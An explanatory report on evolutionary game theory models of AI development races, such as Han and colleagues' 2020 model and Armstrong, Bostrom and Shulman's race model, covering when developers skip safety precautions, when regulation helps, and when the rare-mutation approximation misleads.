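# When evolutionary game models of AI development races give misleading conclusions

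## The AI race model and the advice drawn from it

Evolutionary game theory is a branch of mathematics that describes how behaviours spread through a population when the success of each depends on what others do. Han (2023), in *Evolutionary game theory*, traces it to John Maynard Smith and George R. Price's 1973 study of contests between animals. Economists, physicists, computer scientists and social scientists have since adopted it because firms and people also copy what works. Since 2019, The Anh Han of Teesside University in England and colleagues have used it to study when companies or countries racing to build an artificial intelligence (AI) system will follow or skip safety precautions, and when a government should step in.

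The group did not assume that every race needs rules. In *AI developers often ignore safety in the pursuit of a breakthrough*, an article for general readers in The Conversation, members of the group describe hundreds of separate AI races, some towards marketing software and others towards military uses. They also accept that reluctance to regulate may be justified, because rules can stifle useful work. Data on how developers behave in such races are hard to get, so the group built a mathematical model and worked out what happens in it at different levels of risk and speed.

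### How evolutionary game theory works

Classical game theory usually assumes that players know the rules, reason about one another and choose the best reply. In evolutionary game theory, each player instead follows a fixed rule of behaviour, called a strategy, and earns a payoff that depends on the strategies of the players it meets. From time to time a player compares itself with another, and if the other is doing better, it will probably copy the other's strategy. Alalawi, Bova and colleagues (2024), in *Trust AI Regulation?*, see it as an advantage that players need not be fully rational or fully informed. Biologists interpret a payoff as fitness, the number of offspring an animal leaves, while in a model of firms it measures how often others will imitate a firm.

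A strategy's payoff can change as the strategy spreads. If one developer skips its safety tests while ninety-nine others run them, it always reaches the market first. Once all hundred skip the tests, nobody has a head start, but everybody still carries the risk. Whether skipping takes over is therefore a separate question from whether the developers are better off once it has.

There are two common ways to do the calculation. For an infinitely large population, researchers use replicator dynamics, equations in which strategies that earn more than the average grow. If $x$ is the share of safe developers, and $f_S$ and $f_U$ are the average payoffs of safe and unsafe ones, then

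$$\frac{dx}{dt}=x(1-x)(f_S-f_U).$$

The share of safe developers rises whenever they earn more and falls whenever they earn less, and chance plays no part. Most of the AI race papers instead use a finite population, usually of $Z=100$ developers, where chance copying can spread a poor strategy or eliminate a good one early. Most also assume a well-mixed population, meaning that each developer is equally likely to meet every other.

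The population size $Z$ is the number of developers who can copy one another, which is easy to confuse with the number who compete in a single race. In the basic model, a hundred developers copy one another but race in pairs.

### The race, step by step

*To regulate or not* (Han, Pereira and colleagues, 2019) models two developers who each want to be first to reach a dominant position in some field of AI. It was published in a journal in 2020, so this report calls its model "the 2020 model".

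A developer who takes every precaution needs $W$ rounds of work to reach the target. One who skips precautions works $s$ times as fast, where $s>1$ is the speed advantage, and needs only $W/s$ rounds. With $W=100$ and $s=1.5$, skipping precautions cuts the work from 100 rounds to about 67.

The developer who finishes first wins a prize $B$, here 10,000, and two developers who finish together split it. Each round also brings a smaller benefit $b$, here 4, from products that the unfinished technology makes possible, and the two developers divide it in proportion to their speeds. Taking precautions costs $c$, here 1, per round.

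Skipping precautions carries two dangers. The first is that outsiders may discover the unsafe work and refuse the product, which happens in each round with detection probability $p_{fo}$, here 0.5. The unsafe developer then earns nothing for that round, and a safe rival collects the whole of $b$. The second danger is much more serious. A developer who is always unsafe has a setback probability $p_r$ of losing everything it has gained, including the prize. Han and colleagues assume that this probability is proportional to the share of rounds in which a developer skips precautions, so a developer who skips them half the time runs half the risk.

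The two simplest strategies are safe, where a developer always follows safety precautions, and unsafe, where it never does. They give four possible pairings. In each, a developer's payoff per round is its income for the round plus its share of the prize divided by the number of rounds in the race.

| Developer and rival | Income per round | Prize per round | Payoff per round |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safe against safe | $-c+\frac{b}{2}=1$ | $\frac{B}{2W}=50$ | 51 |
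| Safe against unsafe | $-c+(1-p_{fo})\frac{b}{s+1}+p_{fo}b=1.8$ | 0 | 1.8 |
| Unsafe against safe | $(1-p_{fo})\frac{sb}{s+1}=1.2$ | $\frac{sB}{W}=150$ | $151.2(1-p_r)$ |
| Unsafe against unsafe | $(1-p_{fo}^2)\frac{b}{2}=1.5$ | $\frac{sB}{2W}=75$ | $76.5(1-p_r)$ |

Game theorists usually write such payoffs as a matrix, with a row for the developer's own strategy and a column for the rival's, safe first in both:

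$$\begin{pmatrix}51 & 1.8\\ 151.2(1-p_r) & 76.5(1-p_r)\end{pmatrix}$$

When both developers are unsafe, outsiders catch each one half the time, and a caught developer earns nothing. A developer that escapes earns 2 if its rival also escapes and 4 if the rival is caught, which averages 3. Since it escapes only half the time, its average income is 1.5.

On income alone, a safe developer does better than an unsafe one when the two meet. It earns 1.8 a round against the other's 1.2, because it often has the market to itself. But the prize far outweighs this difference, since it is worth 150 a round to an unsafe winner and a safe developer never gets any of it against an unsafe one.

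These payoffs are per round, so finishing sooner raises a developer's payoff even when the prize is the same. Two unsafe developers split the same 10,000 as two safe ones, but over 67 rounds instead of 100, so each receives 75 a round before any setback, compared with 50 for a safe developer.

Han and colleagues add a third strategy, the conditionally safe developer, who starts safe and then copies the rival's last move. This strategy reacts too late in a race for a large prize, although this kind of tit-for-tat is a well-known defence against cheats in repeated games about cooperation. Against an unsafe rival, the conditionally safe developer falls behind in the first round, then matches the rival's speed and never catches up. It averages about 1.5 a round, while the rival averages $151.5(1-p_r)$. Against a safe rival, it stays safe and earns the same 51 as a safe developer would. Adding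 the strategy barely alters the payoffs, and when the prize dominates, Han and colleagues find the same conditions for safety with or without it.

The figure of 1.5 for conditional safety is not reduced for setbacks, even though the developer skips precautions in every round but the first. This omission is harmless when the prize is 10,000. When the prize hardly matters, it makes conditional safety look stronger than it would under the stated rule about setbacks.

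### Copying, experiment and takeover

The payoffs give the result of each encounter, and a rule for learning turns them into a prediction about the population. Han and colleagues use an imitation rule that physicists know as the Fermi rule. At each step chance picks a developer A and another developer B for comparison. If their payoffs are $f_A$ and $f_B$, A copies B's strategy with probability

$$\frac{1}{1+e^{-\beta(f_B-f_A)}}.$$

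The selection strength, $\beta$, sets how strongly payoff differences affect copying. At $\beta=0$, a developer copies a rival with probability 0.5 whatever their payoffs. At $\beta=0.1$, a common value in the 2020 model, a developer copies a rival earning 10 more with probability 0.73 and a rival earning 50 more with probability 0.99. A developer can still copy a less successful rival, but this becomes rare as the payoff gap widens.

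What developers earn depends on how many of each kind there are. Write $a_{SU}$ for the payoff of a safe developer against an unsafe one, and so on for the other pairings. If $k$ of the $Z$ developers are unsafe, the average payoffs of the two kinds are

$$P_U(k)=\frac{(k-1)a_{UU}+(Z-k)a_{US}}{Z-1},\qquad P_S(k)=\frac{k\,a_{SU}+(Z-k-1)a_{SS}}{Z-1}.$$

The subtractions of 1 are there because nobody races against itself.

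If developers only imitate each other, they eventually all use the same strategy and have nothing different to copy. To keep the process going, the model includes mutation, which means that with probability $\mu$ a developer tries a random strategy instead of copying. The term comes from biology, but here it represents experimentation or error.

The papers then assume that mutations are so rare that each new strategy either spreads to everyone or dies out before the next one appears. This rare-mutation approximation treats the population as uniform at nearly all times, so the only calculation needed for each pair of strategies is how likely a single newcomer is to take over. Han and colleagues adopt it for ease of computation and hold that it does not affect their analytical results.

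That likelihood is the fixation probability. For one unsafe newcomer in a population of safe developers it is

$$\rho_{S\to U}=\left(1+\sum_{i=1}^{Z-1}\prod_{j=1}^{i}e^{-\beta(P_U(j)-P_S(j))}\right)^{-1}.$$

Each factor in the product is the chance, with $j$ unsafe developers, that their number falls by one, divided by the chance that it rises by one. If unsafe developers earn more, the factor is below 1, the sum stays small and takeover becomes likely. If payoffs have no influence ($\beta=0$), every factor equals 1 and the formula gives $1/Z$, the chance each of a hundred strategies would have if luck alone decided which one took over.

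In the example race, with a setback probability of 0.6 and $\beta=0.1$, a lone unsafe developer earns about 60.5 while its 99 safe rivals average 50.5. Its chance of converting all of them is 64 per cent under the formula, compared with 1 per cent under random copying. Otherwise, it usually abandons its strategy within the first few comparisons. A lone safe developer among 99 unsafe ones earns 1.8 while they average about 31, and it has almost no chance of converting them all.

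From the fixation probabilities follows the stationary distribution, the share of time the population spends in each state over the very long run. With two strategies the population is uniformly unsafe for a share

$$\frac{\rho_{S\to U}}{\rho_{S\to U}+\rho_{U\to S}}$$

of the time. With three strategies there are three uniform states, and a newcomer is equally likely to bring either of the two missing strategies, so the chance of moving from one state to another is half the corresponding fixation probability. Han and colleagues build a table of these chances, a Markov chain, and compute the long-run shares from it. Charts in this literature label the result the "frequency" of unsafe development, which invites a misreading. Under the rare-mutation approximation, a frequency of 0.9 does not mean that ninety developers in a hundred are unsafe today. It means that all of them are unsafe for nine-tenths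 of the time and none of them for nearly all the rest.

There is a short cut to the answer. Dividing one fixation probability by the other cancels most of the terms, and in a large population it leaves

$$\frac{\rho_{U\to S}}{\rho_{S\to U}}\approx \exp\left(\frac{\beta Z}{2}\,(a_{SS}+a_{SU}-a_{US}-a_{UU})\right).$$

Safety is the more likely of the two strategies to take over if $a_{SS}+a_{SU}$ is larger than $a_{US}+a_{UU}$. This condition is called risk dominance, and it means that safety does better against an opponent who is equally likely to play either strategy. The formula also explains why the model's predictions switch abruptly. With $\beta=0.1$ and $Z=100$, it multiplies the difference between the two sums by 5, so if one sum exceeds the other by 1, the strategy with the larger sum is about 150 times as likely to take over as the other.

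Risk dominance matters most in a coordination game, where each strategy does best when it is common. The example race becomes a coordination game when the probability of a setback is 0.7. Among safe developers, being safe then gives a higher payoff than being unsafe (51 against 45.4), and among unsafe developers, being unsafe gives the higher payoff (23 against 1.8). Each strategy's two payoffs add up to 52.8 for safe development and 68.3 for unsafe development, so unsafe development is risk-dominant, even though everyone would get more than twice as much if all were safe instead of unsafe.

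### The three zones of a fast race

A race is fast when the final prize outweighs the income earned on the way, meaning that $B/W$ is much larger than $b$. In the example, $B/W$ is 100 and $b$ is 4. In a fast race, the smaller terms in the payoffs hardly matter, and most of the 2020 model's implications follow from two short calculations.

To find which strategy is better for all, compare a population of safe developers with a population of unsafe ones. Safety gives the higher average payoff when

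$$\frac{B}{2W}>(1-p_r)\frac{sB}{2W},\qquad\text{that is, when}\qquad p_r>1-\frac{1}{s}.$$

"Better for all" has a narrow meaning in this comparison: it refers to the average payoff of the developers themselves.

To find which strategy spreads, apply risk dominance. A safe developer earns $B/2W$ against its own kind and next to nothing against an unsafe one. An unsafe developer earns $sB/W$ against a safe rival and $sB/2W$ against its own kind, both reduced by the risk of a setback. Safety therefore spreads when

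$$\frac{B}{2W}>(1-p_r)\frac{3sB}{2W},\qquad\text{that is, when}\qquad p_r>1-\frac{1}{3s}.$$

At a speed advantage of 1.5, the two boundaries are 0.33 and 0.78. Leaving out the small terms barely changes them, since the full payoffs in the example give 0.33 and 0.77.

The boundaries define three zones. The table gives an example from each, with the average payoff per round if all developers behave alike.

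| Zone | Setback probability at $s=1.5$ | Example | All safe | All unsafe | What spreads |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Innovation | below 0.33 | 0.1 | 51 | 68.9 | unsafe development |
| Dilemma | 0.33 to 0.78 | 0.6 | 51 | 30.6 | unsafe development |
| Compliance | above 0.78 | 0.9 | 51 | 7.7 | safety |

In the compliance zone, setbacks are so likely that developers who copy successful rivals end up taking precautions anyway, and a rule requiring safety would be redundant. In the innovation zone, skipping precautions spreads and also gives the highest average payoff, because setbacks are rare and everyone reaches the goal sooner. Enforcing safety there would lower the average payoff in the example from 68.9 to 51.

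The conflict lies in the dilemma zone. Developers would each earn 51 if all were safe, but each does well by cutting corners while the others do not, so the habit spreads and they end up with 30.6. In a fast race, Han and colleagues see a need for regulation only in this zone. In the abstract of the journal version, *To Regulate or Not*, they warn that regulating under all conditions of risk and timing "may not have the anticipated effect".

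Both boundaries rise with the speed advantage $s$, from 0.5 and 0.83 at $s=2$ to 0.8 and 0.93 at $s=5$. The dilemma zone spans $2/(3s)$ in setback probability, so it narrows as cutting corners saves more time, mostly because the innovation zone grows. At $s=5$, a technology with a 75% chance of ruining its developer falls in the innovation zone, so under the model it is best built without precautions.

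Two variations test how firm the boundaries are. In one, Han and colleagues let a setback damage the safe rival too. In a fast race nothing moves, since a safe developer who has lost to an unsafe one has almost nothing left to lose. In the other they put $N$ developers into each race instead of two. The lower boundary stays at $1-1/s$, but the upper one becomes

$$1-\frac{1}{N H_N s},\qquad H_N=1+\frac12+\dots+\frac1N.$$

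With two developers, $N H_N$ is 3, which reproduces the earlier result. At a speed advantage of 1.5, going from two developers to five raises the upper boundary from 0.78 to 0.94. With more developers, it is more likely that at least one cuts corners and wins, so the dilemma zone grows until the compliance zone almost disappears.

### Slow races

A race is slow when the final prize does not outweigh the income earned along the way. If the race in the example lasts a million rounds instead of 100 and nothing else changes, the prize is worth only a hundredth of a unit per round, and the previously negligible market income decides the outcome. Speed then matters much less, and detection becomes the important factor. Two safe developers each earn about 1 per round, while two unsafe ones each earn about $1.5(1-p_r)$, which is more than 1 as long as the setback probability $p_r$ is below a third.

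When the setback probability is 0.2, two unsafe developers would earn 1.2 a round each, a fifth more than two safe ones. Safe development still spreads, because an unsafe developer who meets a safe one loses half its rounds to detection and averages just under 1 a round, while the safe one averages 1.8. The slow race therefore also has a dilemma zone, but a reversed one, in which developers settle on safety although they would earn more if all took the risk. Han and colleagues conclude that a regulator should encourage risk-taking in this zone, and one means they discuss is less monitoring. With no detection, unsafe development would spread in this example, and developers would each earn about 1.6 a round.

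At still lower risk, the slow race can become a coexistence game, in which a strategy earns more than the other when it is rare. With a setback probability of 0.1, an unsafe newcomer earns 1.09 among safe developers earning 1.0, and a safe newcomer earns 1.8 among unsafe developers earning 1.36. Imitation therefore moves the population towards a mixture of safe and unsafe developers.

The model does not determine whether a technology is in a fast or a slow race, so that is a matter of judgement. In 2023, Han expected that an AI able to do anything humans do would probably take very long to develop, but that self-driving cars safer than the average driver would not.

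### What the papers advise

Later papers keep the core of the 2020 model and change one part at a time. *Artificial Intelligence Development Races in Heterogeneous Settings* (Cimpeanu, Santos and colleagues, 2020) replaces the well-mixed population with networks in which some developers have far more rivals than others. *Mediating artificial intelligence developments through negative and positive incentives* (Han, Pereira and colleagues, 2020) lets safe developers slow down unsafe rivals or speed up safe ones, though doing either slows their own progress. In *Voluntary safety commitments provide an escape from over-regulation in AI development* (Han, Lenaerts and colleagues, 2021), developers may pledge before the race starts to develop safely, and only those who break the pledge are punished.

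Alalawi and colleagues depart further from the original model. They drop the race and study populations of users, AI developers and regulators, in which members of each population imitate its most successful members. *Trust or Check?* (2026) models users who deal with the same developer repeatedly and decide how closely to monitor it. *Social physics in the age of artificial intelligence* (Han, Leibo and colleagues, 2026), an overview of the field, includes how users' trust affects developers among the things most race models still leave out.

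A practical difficulty runs through the advice. To know which zone a race is in, a regulator needs its setback probability and speed advantage, and for a new technology nobody has measured either. Several of the papers connect this with the Collingridge dilemma, named after David Collingridge, who wrote on the social control of technology: the effects of a technology are hard to foresee before people use it widely, and hard to control afterwards. Some of the proposals are attempts to find measures that do little harm if the regulator has guessed the zone wrongly. The main advice comes to five points:

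1. Regulate a fast race only when it lies in the dilemma zone.
2. Encourage risk-taking in those slow races where caution spreads but costs developers more than it saves.
3. Expect less need for rules on uneven networks, and target the best-connected developers.
4. Reward regulators who catch unsafe developers, and help users judge which regulators are effective.
5. Avoid blanket sanctions on risk-taking; reward safe conduct, or punish only broken pledges.

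## Three views of what the model can tell a regulator

Researchers who study AI races disagree about how far a regulator should rely on advice from evolutionary game models. Some use a simple model to match kinds of race to kinds of rule. Others use the same mathematics but trust a conclusion only after checking whether it holds under different assumptions about who competes with whom and how behaviour changes. Some economists, political scientists and philosophers would instead model a few firms or governments that try to work out what their rivals will do. Several researchers hold more than one of these views, sometimes within a single paper.

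### A map where data are missing

The argument for simple models starts from the Collingridge dilemma. Officials who cannot wait for good evidence will act on some view of the race anyway, and a written model at least has assumptions that anyone can inspect and change.

Han and colleagues think a regulator using the 2020 model needs to know whether a technology will arrive early or late, but that the exact date is not crucial. Rough estimates can be enough for the other inputs too. For example, at a speed advantage of 1.5, an official who knows only that the setback probability is between 0.4 and 0.7 can tell that a fast race is in the dilemma zone.

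The model's map is useful only if its boundaries stay in place when details change, and Han and colleagues tested several changes. In one, a developer caught skipping precautions loses its income in every later round instead of just one. This makes no difference in a fast race, but a slow race then behaves as if detection were certain. Han and colleagues also list possibilities they left out, for example, that discovering unsafe work might lengthen the race and that a target as broad as human-level AI might require the results of several races.

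The paper claims to adopt the rare-mutation approximation "without affecting analytical results". Read narrowly, this claim is correct, because the mutation rate appears in neither boundary of the dilemma zone. But the mutation rate, which is how often developers try something new, does affect whether "safety is more likely to take over" implies "developers will mostly be safe".

Alalawi and colleagues propose a more modest use for their model of users, developers and regulators, as a tool for "thinking through what assumptions policymakers must make" if a policy is to work. An official might believe that heavier fines will make developers safe. In the basic version of the model, enforcement costs regulators money and brings them nothing in return, so they neglect it however heavy the fine. The official learns that the plan assumes regulators have some reason to enforce the rules, which is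 useful to know even if none of the model's predictions are accurate.

### Checking the advice against structure and dynamics

The argument for more checking is that the policy conclusion drawn from a model depends on both its payoffs and its process, and changing the process alone can reverse it. In the example race with a setback probability of 0.7, each strategy does best when it is common. Under the rare-mutation approximation, the population spends nearly all of the very long run with everybody unsafe, which puts the race in the dilemma zone and implies that regulation is needed. Under replicator dynamics with the same payoffs, safe developers earn more than unsafe ones whenever they make up more than about 79 per cent of the population. An industry that starts 85 per cent safe therefore becomes entirely safe and remains so, and a regulator could leave it alone.

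Who interacts with whom can matter as much, so Cimpeanu and colleagues replaced the well-mixed population with networks. Alalawi and colleagues defend simple models, but they propose going further in this direction by treating regulatory blocs as loosely connected islands. Developers would move to places whose rules suit them, and regulators would copy blocs that do better. This model could represent a company that relocates to escape a rule, which a model with a single well-mixed population cannot.

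Han and colleagues make a related criticism of the race assumption in their 2026 overview, *Social physics in the age of artificial intelligence*. They write that existing models largely concern winner-takes-all arms races, whereas several AI products may survive side by side. Openly available models already coexist with commercial ones and differ from them in price and use. Developers can also cooperate, for example by sharing safety benchmarks or by attacking one another's systems to find weaknesses. Another possibility is the Windfall Clause, a proposal for sharing extraordinary AI profits widely. *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* mostly avoids the word "race", out of concern that such talk could encourage one.

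A short calculation shows how much the winner-takes-all assumption matters in the 2020 model. Suppose that a safe developer who finishes behind an unsafe one still receives a share $q$ of the prize, and the unsafe winner gets the rest. Ignoring the small terms, safety then spreads in a fast race when

$$p_r>1-\frac{1+2q}{s(3-2q)}.$$

When $q=0$, this is the original boundary, which is 0.78 at a speed advantage of 1.5. If the runner-up gets a quarter of the prize, the boundary drops to 0.60. If the winner and runner-up always split the prize evenly, it drops to 0.33 and the dilemma zone vanishes. The lower boundary does not move, because it comes from comparing populations in which everyone finishes together.

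Han and Tom Lenaerts, a computer scientist in Brussels, worked on both the 2020 model and the overview, so some of this criticism comes from people who built the model. They and their co-authors write that AI development often has "winner-takes-most dynamics", but they object to studying little besides the winner-takes-all case. They also defend one feature of the race models, arguing that the worst risks of advanced AI may fall first on its developers and immediate users, whereas everybody shares the risk of climate change. They complain that race models leave out not only users but also institutions and public scandals, which might change what developers gain by cutting corners.

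Running a model on ten networks shows how fragile a conclusion is, but not which network is right, because nobody has good data on the real network of AI developers. Han and colleagues propose calibrating evolutionary models with experiments and field data. This would help, but that work has barely begun for AI races.

### A few strategists who look ahead

It is natural to assume that many small firms will copy the successful ones. This is a less natural assumption for a few companies or governments that employ people to anticipate their rivals, and a race that happens only once has no earlier winners to copy. Modellers who take this view usually look for a Nash equilibrium, a set of choices in which no player can do better by changing only its own.

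The best-known example is *Racing to the Precipice* (2013), by Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, then at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute. It became a journal article in 2016. In the model, $n$ teams compete to build the first true AI. Each team has a random capability $c$ between 0 and $\mu$ and chooses a safety level $s$ between 0 and 1 (here $s$ is not the speed advantage). The team with the highest $c-s$ wins. Its AI works with probability $s$ and otherwise causes a disaster. Each team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0 and a rival's success at $1-e$, where $e$ measures enmity between teams.

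If nobody knows anybody's capability, including their own, the equilibrium takes one line to find. A team that lowers its safety by a small amount $\varepsilon$ raises its chance of winning by $\varepsilon/\mu$, and a win is worth $es$ more to it than a rival's win. But it would have won anyway with probability $1/n$, and in that case it has added $\varepsilon$ to the risk of disaster. The gain and loss balance when

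$$\frac{es}{\mu}=\frac{1}{n},\qquad\text{so}\qquad s=\frac{\mu}{en},$$

or full safety if that figure exceeds 1. Armstrong and colleagues solve two further cases, one where each team knows only its own capability and one where all capabilities are public. The table gives the probability of disaster for $\mu=2$ and $e=1$. At these values a rival's success is as bad as a disaster, and differences in capability can be up to twice as large as the most a team can gain by dropping every precaution.

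| What teams know | Two teams | Five teams |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody's capability | 0% | 60% |
| Only their own | 33% | 67% |
| Everybody's | 42% | 67% |

More teams and more enmity between them generally increase the danger. Surprisingly, knowledge also increases it, because a team that learns it is weak, or that a rival is close behind, has a reason to cut safety that it would otherwise lack. Extra teams reduce the danger if teams know only their own capability and capability matters a great deal, because a weak and therefore reckless team is then less likely to win.

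In that model the team with the highest score always wins. Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, information, and risk in international technology races*, published in a journal the following year, allow for luck. Two states race, and if $k$ is capability minus safety, state $i$ beats state $j$ with probability

$$\frac{e^{mk_i}}{e^{mk_i}+e^{mk_j}}.$$

Here $e$ is the base of natural logarithms and $m$ is the decisiveness of the race. When $m$ is 6, a state that leads by 0.1 wins 65 per cent of the time, and one that leads by 0.5 wins 95 per cent of the time. As $m$ grows without limit, the leader always wins, and the model gives the same result as that of Armstrong and colleagues.

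When the model includes luck, the warning about information no longer holds in general. States that can see each other's capabilities may find that they are far apart and compete less hard, or that they are close and cut safety drastically. Emery-Xu and colleagues find that the second effect outweighs the first only in very decisive races. In the case they plot, public knowledge becomes safer than private knowledge once $m$ falls below about 6. Knowing nobody's capability is still at least as safe as knowing only one's own.

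They illustrate the point with the missile race of the 1950s, when the United States wrongly believed it was far behind and hurried. By 1961 it had 40 intercontinental missiles and had learned that the Soviet Union had 4. This fits the model, but they chose the case to illustrate it, and they concede that decisiveness is difficult to quantify. A regulator would need to know the decisiveness to decide whether to make laboratories disclose their progress.

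Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn (2026) examine market structure in *The AGI Race and Existential Risk*. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that matches or exceeds people across a wide range of intellectual tasks. In their model, firms divide scarce resources between speed, which improves their chance of reaching AGI first, and safety, which makes a catastrophe less likely but delays arrival. When the same total resources are spread over more firms, a larger share goes to speed, so AGI arrives sooner and is more dangerous.

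There is also a critical number of firms below which reaching AGI has positive expected value for them. Above it, they race even though the expected value is negative. Wioletta Dziuda's explanation, in a 2026 article from UChicago Harris, the University of Chicago's public policy school, is that a catastrophe would hit a firm whether or not it took part, so it may as well try to win. This would explain why some heads of AI companies warn about the technology and ask for regulation but still invest billions in it. Limiting firms' computing power, a popular policy, slows the race. But Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues find that extra resources per firm reduce danger below the critical number and increase it above, so a limit could make AGI less safe when there are few firms.

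Foresight alone does not settle how many competitors are too many. Polborn (2025), in *Competitive development of dangerous technologies*, has $N$ players choose how few restraints to put on a technology, and the least restrained choice determines the risk of a catastrophe for all. If winning is worth $\pi$ to the most reckless player and a catastrophe costs 1, the pull towards still fewer restraints is proportional to

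$$\frac{\pi(N-1)}{N(N+\pi)}.$$

For $\pi=0.5$ the pull falls from 0.10 with two players to 0.07 with five, because a small advantage is less likely to decide the winner when there are more rivals. Polborn therefore calls two competitors the worst case, which is almost the opposite of what Polborn and co-authors found about AGI a year later. The formula supports Polborn's claim only if the benefit of winning is smaller than the harm from a catastrophe. At $\pi=10$ the pull rises from 0.42 with two players to 0.53 with five.

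*AI Safety and Competition* (Choi, Jeon and Menicucci, 2026) finds that firms sometimes deploy AI too early, to gain a first-mover advantage, and sometimes too late, because they would rather learn from a rival's experiments than run their own.

These modellers and the defenders of simple maps hold similar views on some points. Armstrong and colleagues list several refinements they could have made and conclude that the simple model is enough for useful insights. They also suggest that real teams might reach the equilibrium in small steps, with each team reducing its precautions in response to the others, which requires much less foresight than solving the game.

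### Where the views part

Much of the disagreement concerns facts about developers that the models assume. One is how often developers try new approaches. The 2020 model describes an industry that is nearly always uniform, which is reasonable if developers rarely experiment, but with frequent experimentation safe and unsafe developers will exist side by side. Another is how long change takes. A long-run average is of little use to a regulator if the long run lasts centuries, and the equilibrium models leave out how the industry reaches equilibrium. A third is who competes with whom, since a result for a hundred interchangeable developers may not apply to five unequal ones.

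There is some evidence on how developers learn, but it comes from people playing the part of developers. Fernández Domingos and Han (2026), in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, paired 338 online participants in races that lasted nine rounds on average. When a player had just played safe and the race was level, the odds of the player's next move being unsafe were nearly twice as high if the rival had just played unsafe. Players who fell behind also took more risks. This behaviour differs from both copying whoever earns more and solving the whole game in advance. The evolutionary model they fitted to the results matched best with very weak selection and a mutation rate of 0.05, or one random trial in every twenty revisions. They found the behavioural patterns in exploratory analyses, after the data had failed to support their preregistered hypotheses,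 and the model was fitted to only three levels of risk.

The views also differ over whose losses count, and better data would not settle that. The 2020 model ranks outcomes by the developers' own average payoff. In the models of Armstrong, Emery-Xu, Polborn and their colleagues, a disaster harms every competitor, and races are judged mainly by how likely they are to end in disaster. By that measure, the race with a 75 per cent chance of ruin that the 2020 model places in the innovation zone would be among the most dangerous.

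## When the rare-mutation approximation holds for two strategies

The long-run shares in the 2020 model depend on the assumption that each new strategy takes over or dies out before the next one appears. This rare-mutation approximation is easy to check when developers choose only between safe and unsafe, because a population of 100 developers has only 101 possible states, one for each number of safe developers from 0 to 100, and that number changes by at most one at a time. The approximation causes little error in fast races. In some slow races it misses a mixture of safe and unsafe developers, and how much this matters depends on how strongly developers respond to small differences in income.

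### From 101 states to two

When everybody is safe, nothing changes until somebody experiments. Half of all experiments are with unsafe development, so an unsafe newcomer appears with probability $\mu/2$ per step, and it goes on to convert everyone with probability $\rho_{S\to U}$. If nobody else experiments in the meantime, the industry switches from all safe to all unsafe at a rate of $\frac{\mu}{2}\rho_{S\to U}$ and back at a rate of $\frac{\mu}{2}\rho_{U\to S}$. Over the very long run there must be as many switches one way as the other. With $\pi_S$ and $\pi_U$ for the shares of time spent all safe and all unsafe,

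$$\pi_S\,\frac{\mu}{2}\,\rho_{S\to U}=\pi_U\,\frac{\mu}{2}\,\rho_{U\to S}.$$

The factor $\mu/2$ cancels, which is why the model's predicted frequencies contain no mutation rate.

Fudenberg and Imhof (2006), in *Imitation Processes with Small Mutations*, proved that this shortcut gives the correct limit for any number of strategies as the mutation rate approaches zero. With three strategies, a hundred developers can form 5,151 different mixtures, but the shortcut involves only the three uniform states. McAvoy (2015), in *Comment on "Imitation processes with small mutations"*, gave another proof that also covers processes where some uniform states cannot be reached from others.

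Fudenberg and Imhof point out that behaviour inside a mixed population affects the limit only through which strategy takes over. If payoffs hold an industry at, say, 80 safe developers and 20 unsafe ones for a thousand years, the approximation gives that mixture a share of zero, because in the limit the wait for the next mutation is much longer than a thousand years. The approximation also doesn't capture how fast the industry changes, since halving $\mu$ doubles the wait for every switch without changing the shares.

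### Which game each race is

How much this loses depends on whether payoffs ever favour a mixture. The classification below compares the four payoffs at each setback probability in the fast race from the first section ($s=1.5$, $W=100$).

| Setback probability | Best against a safe rival | Best against an unsafe rival | Kind of game |
|---|---|---|---|
| below 0.33 | unsafe | unsafe | unsafe development dominates and pays everyone more |
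| 0.33 to 0.66 | unsafe | unsafe | prisoner's dilemma |
| 0.66 to 0.98 | safe | unsafe | coordination game |
| above 0.98 | safe | safe | safe development dominates |

In a prisoner's dilemma, a developer earns more by cutting corners whatever its rival does, but both would earn more if both were safe. The 2020 model's dilemma zone, from 0.33 to about 0.77, is a prisoner's dilemma only below 0.66, where a single unsafe developer in a safe industry earns more than its rivals. Above 0.66 it is a different game, in which that developer earns less than its rivals and unsafe development spreads from a safe start only if chance first raises its share above a threshold.

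A fast race is never a coexistence game, because that would require unsafe development to have a higher payoff against a safe rival and safe development to have a higher payoff against an unsafe rival. The first condition holds only below 0.66, and the second only above 0.98.

By contrast, in the slow race with $W$ at a million rounds and detection at 0.5, a developer with an unsafe rival always earns more by being safe. A developer with a safe rival earns more by being unsafe if the setback probability is below about 0.17. The race is therefore a coexistence game below that probability, and safety dominates above it.

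In the example from the first section, with a setback probability of 0.1, an unsafe developer has an advantage of 0.0885 a round when its rival is safe, and a disadvantage of 0.443 when its rival is unsafe. If $x$ is the share of safe developers, the two kinds earn the same when

$$0.0885\,x=0.443\,(1-x),\qquad\text{so}\qquad x\approx0.83.$$

Under replicator dynamics, the industry would settle at 83 per cent safe, but the rare-mutation approximation has no state for this outcome.

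### How rare is rare enough

Researchers had long relied on a rule of thumb, based partly on simulations, that mutation is rare enough if $\mu Z^2$ is well below 1. Wu, Gokhale and colleagues replaced it with a theorem in *How small are small mutation rates?* (2011). They measure the error by adding up the differences between the true and approximate shares over all states and halving the sum. An error of 0 means the two distributions are identical, and 1 means they do not overlap.

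For every two-strategy game except a coexistence game, they show that the error stays below a chosen tolerance $\varepsilon$ if $\mu$ is below $\varepsilon$ times a quantity of the order of

$$\frac{1}{Z\ln Z}.$$

For a coexistence game they find a much tighter bound, of the order of

$$Z^{-1/2}e^{-Z},$$

and they describe it as necessary but not sufficient. With a hundred developers the two quantities are about 0.002 and $4\times10^{-45}$. No real industry could meet the second.

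The gap arises because a stable mixture can last a long time. *Finite-population evolution with rare mutations in asymmetric games* explains that the population can stay near the mixture for so long that another mutation is likely before either strategy dies out. Ashcroft, Traulsen and Galla (2015), in *When the mean is not enough*, likewise find that the time until one strategy is lost in a coexistence game grows exponentially with population size.

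*Stochastic Evolutionary Dynamics of Trust Games with Asymmetric Parameters* (2020) treats $1/(Z\ln Z)$ as the cut-off below which mutation is small enough, but in the theorem the cut-off is this value multiplied by the tolerated error. A tolerance of 5 per cent therefore lowers the milder figure from 0.002 to 0.0001.

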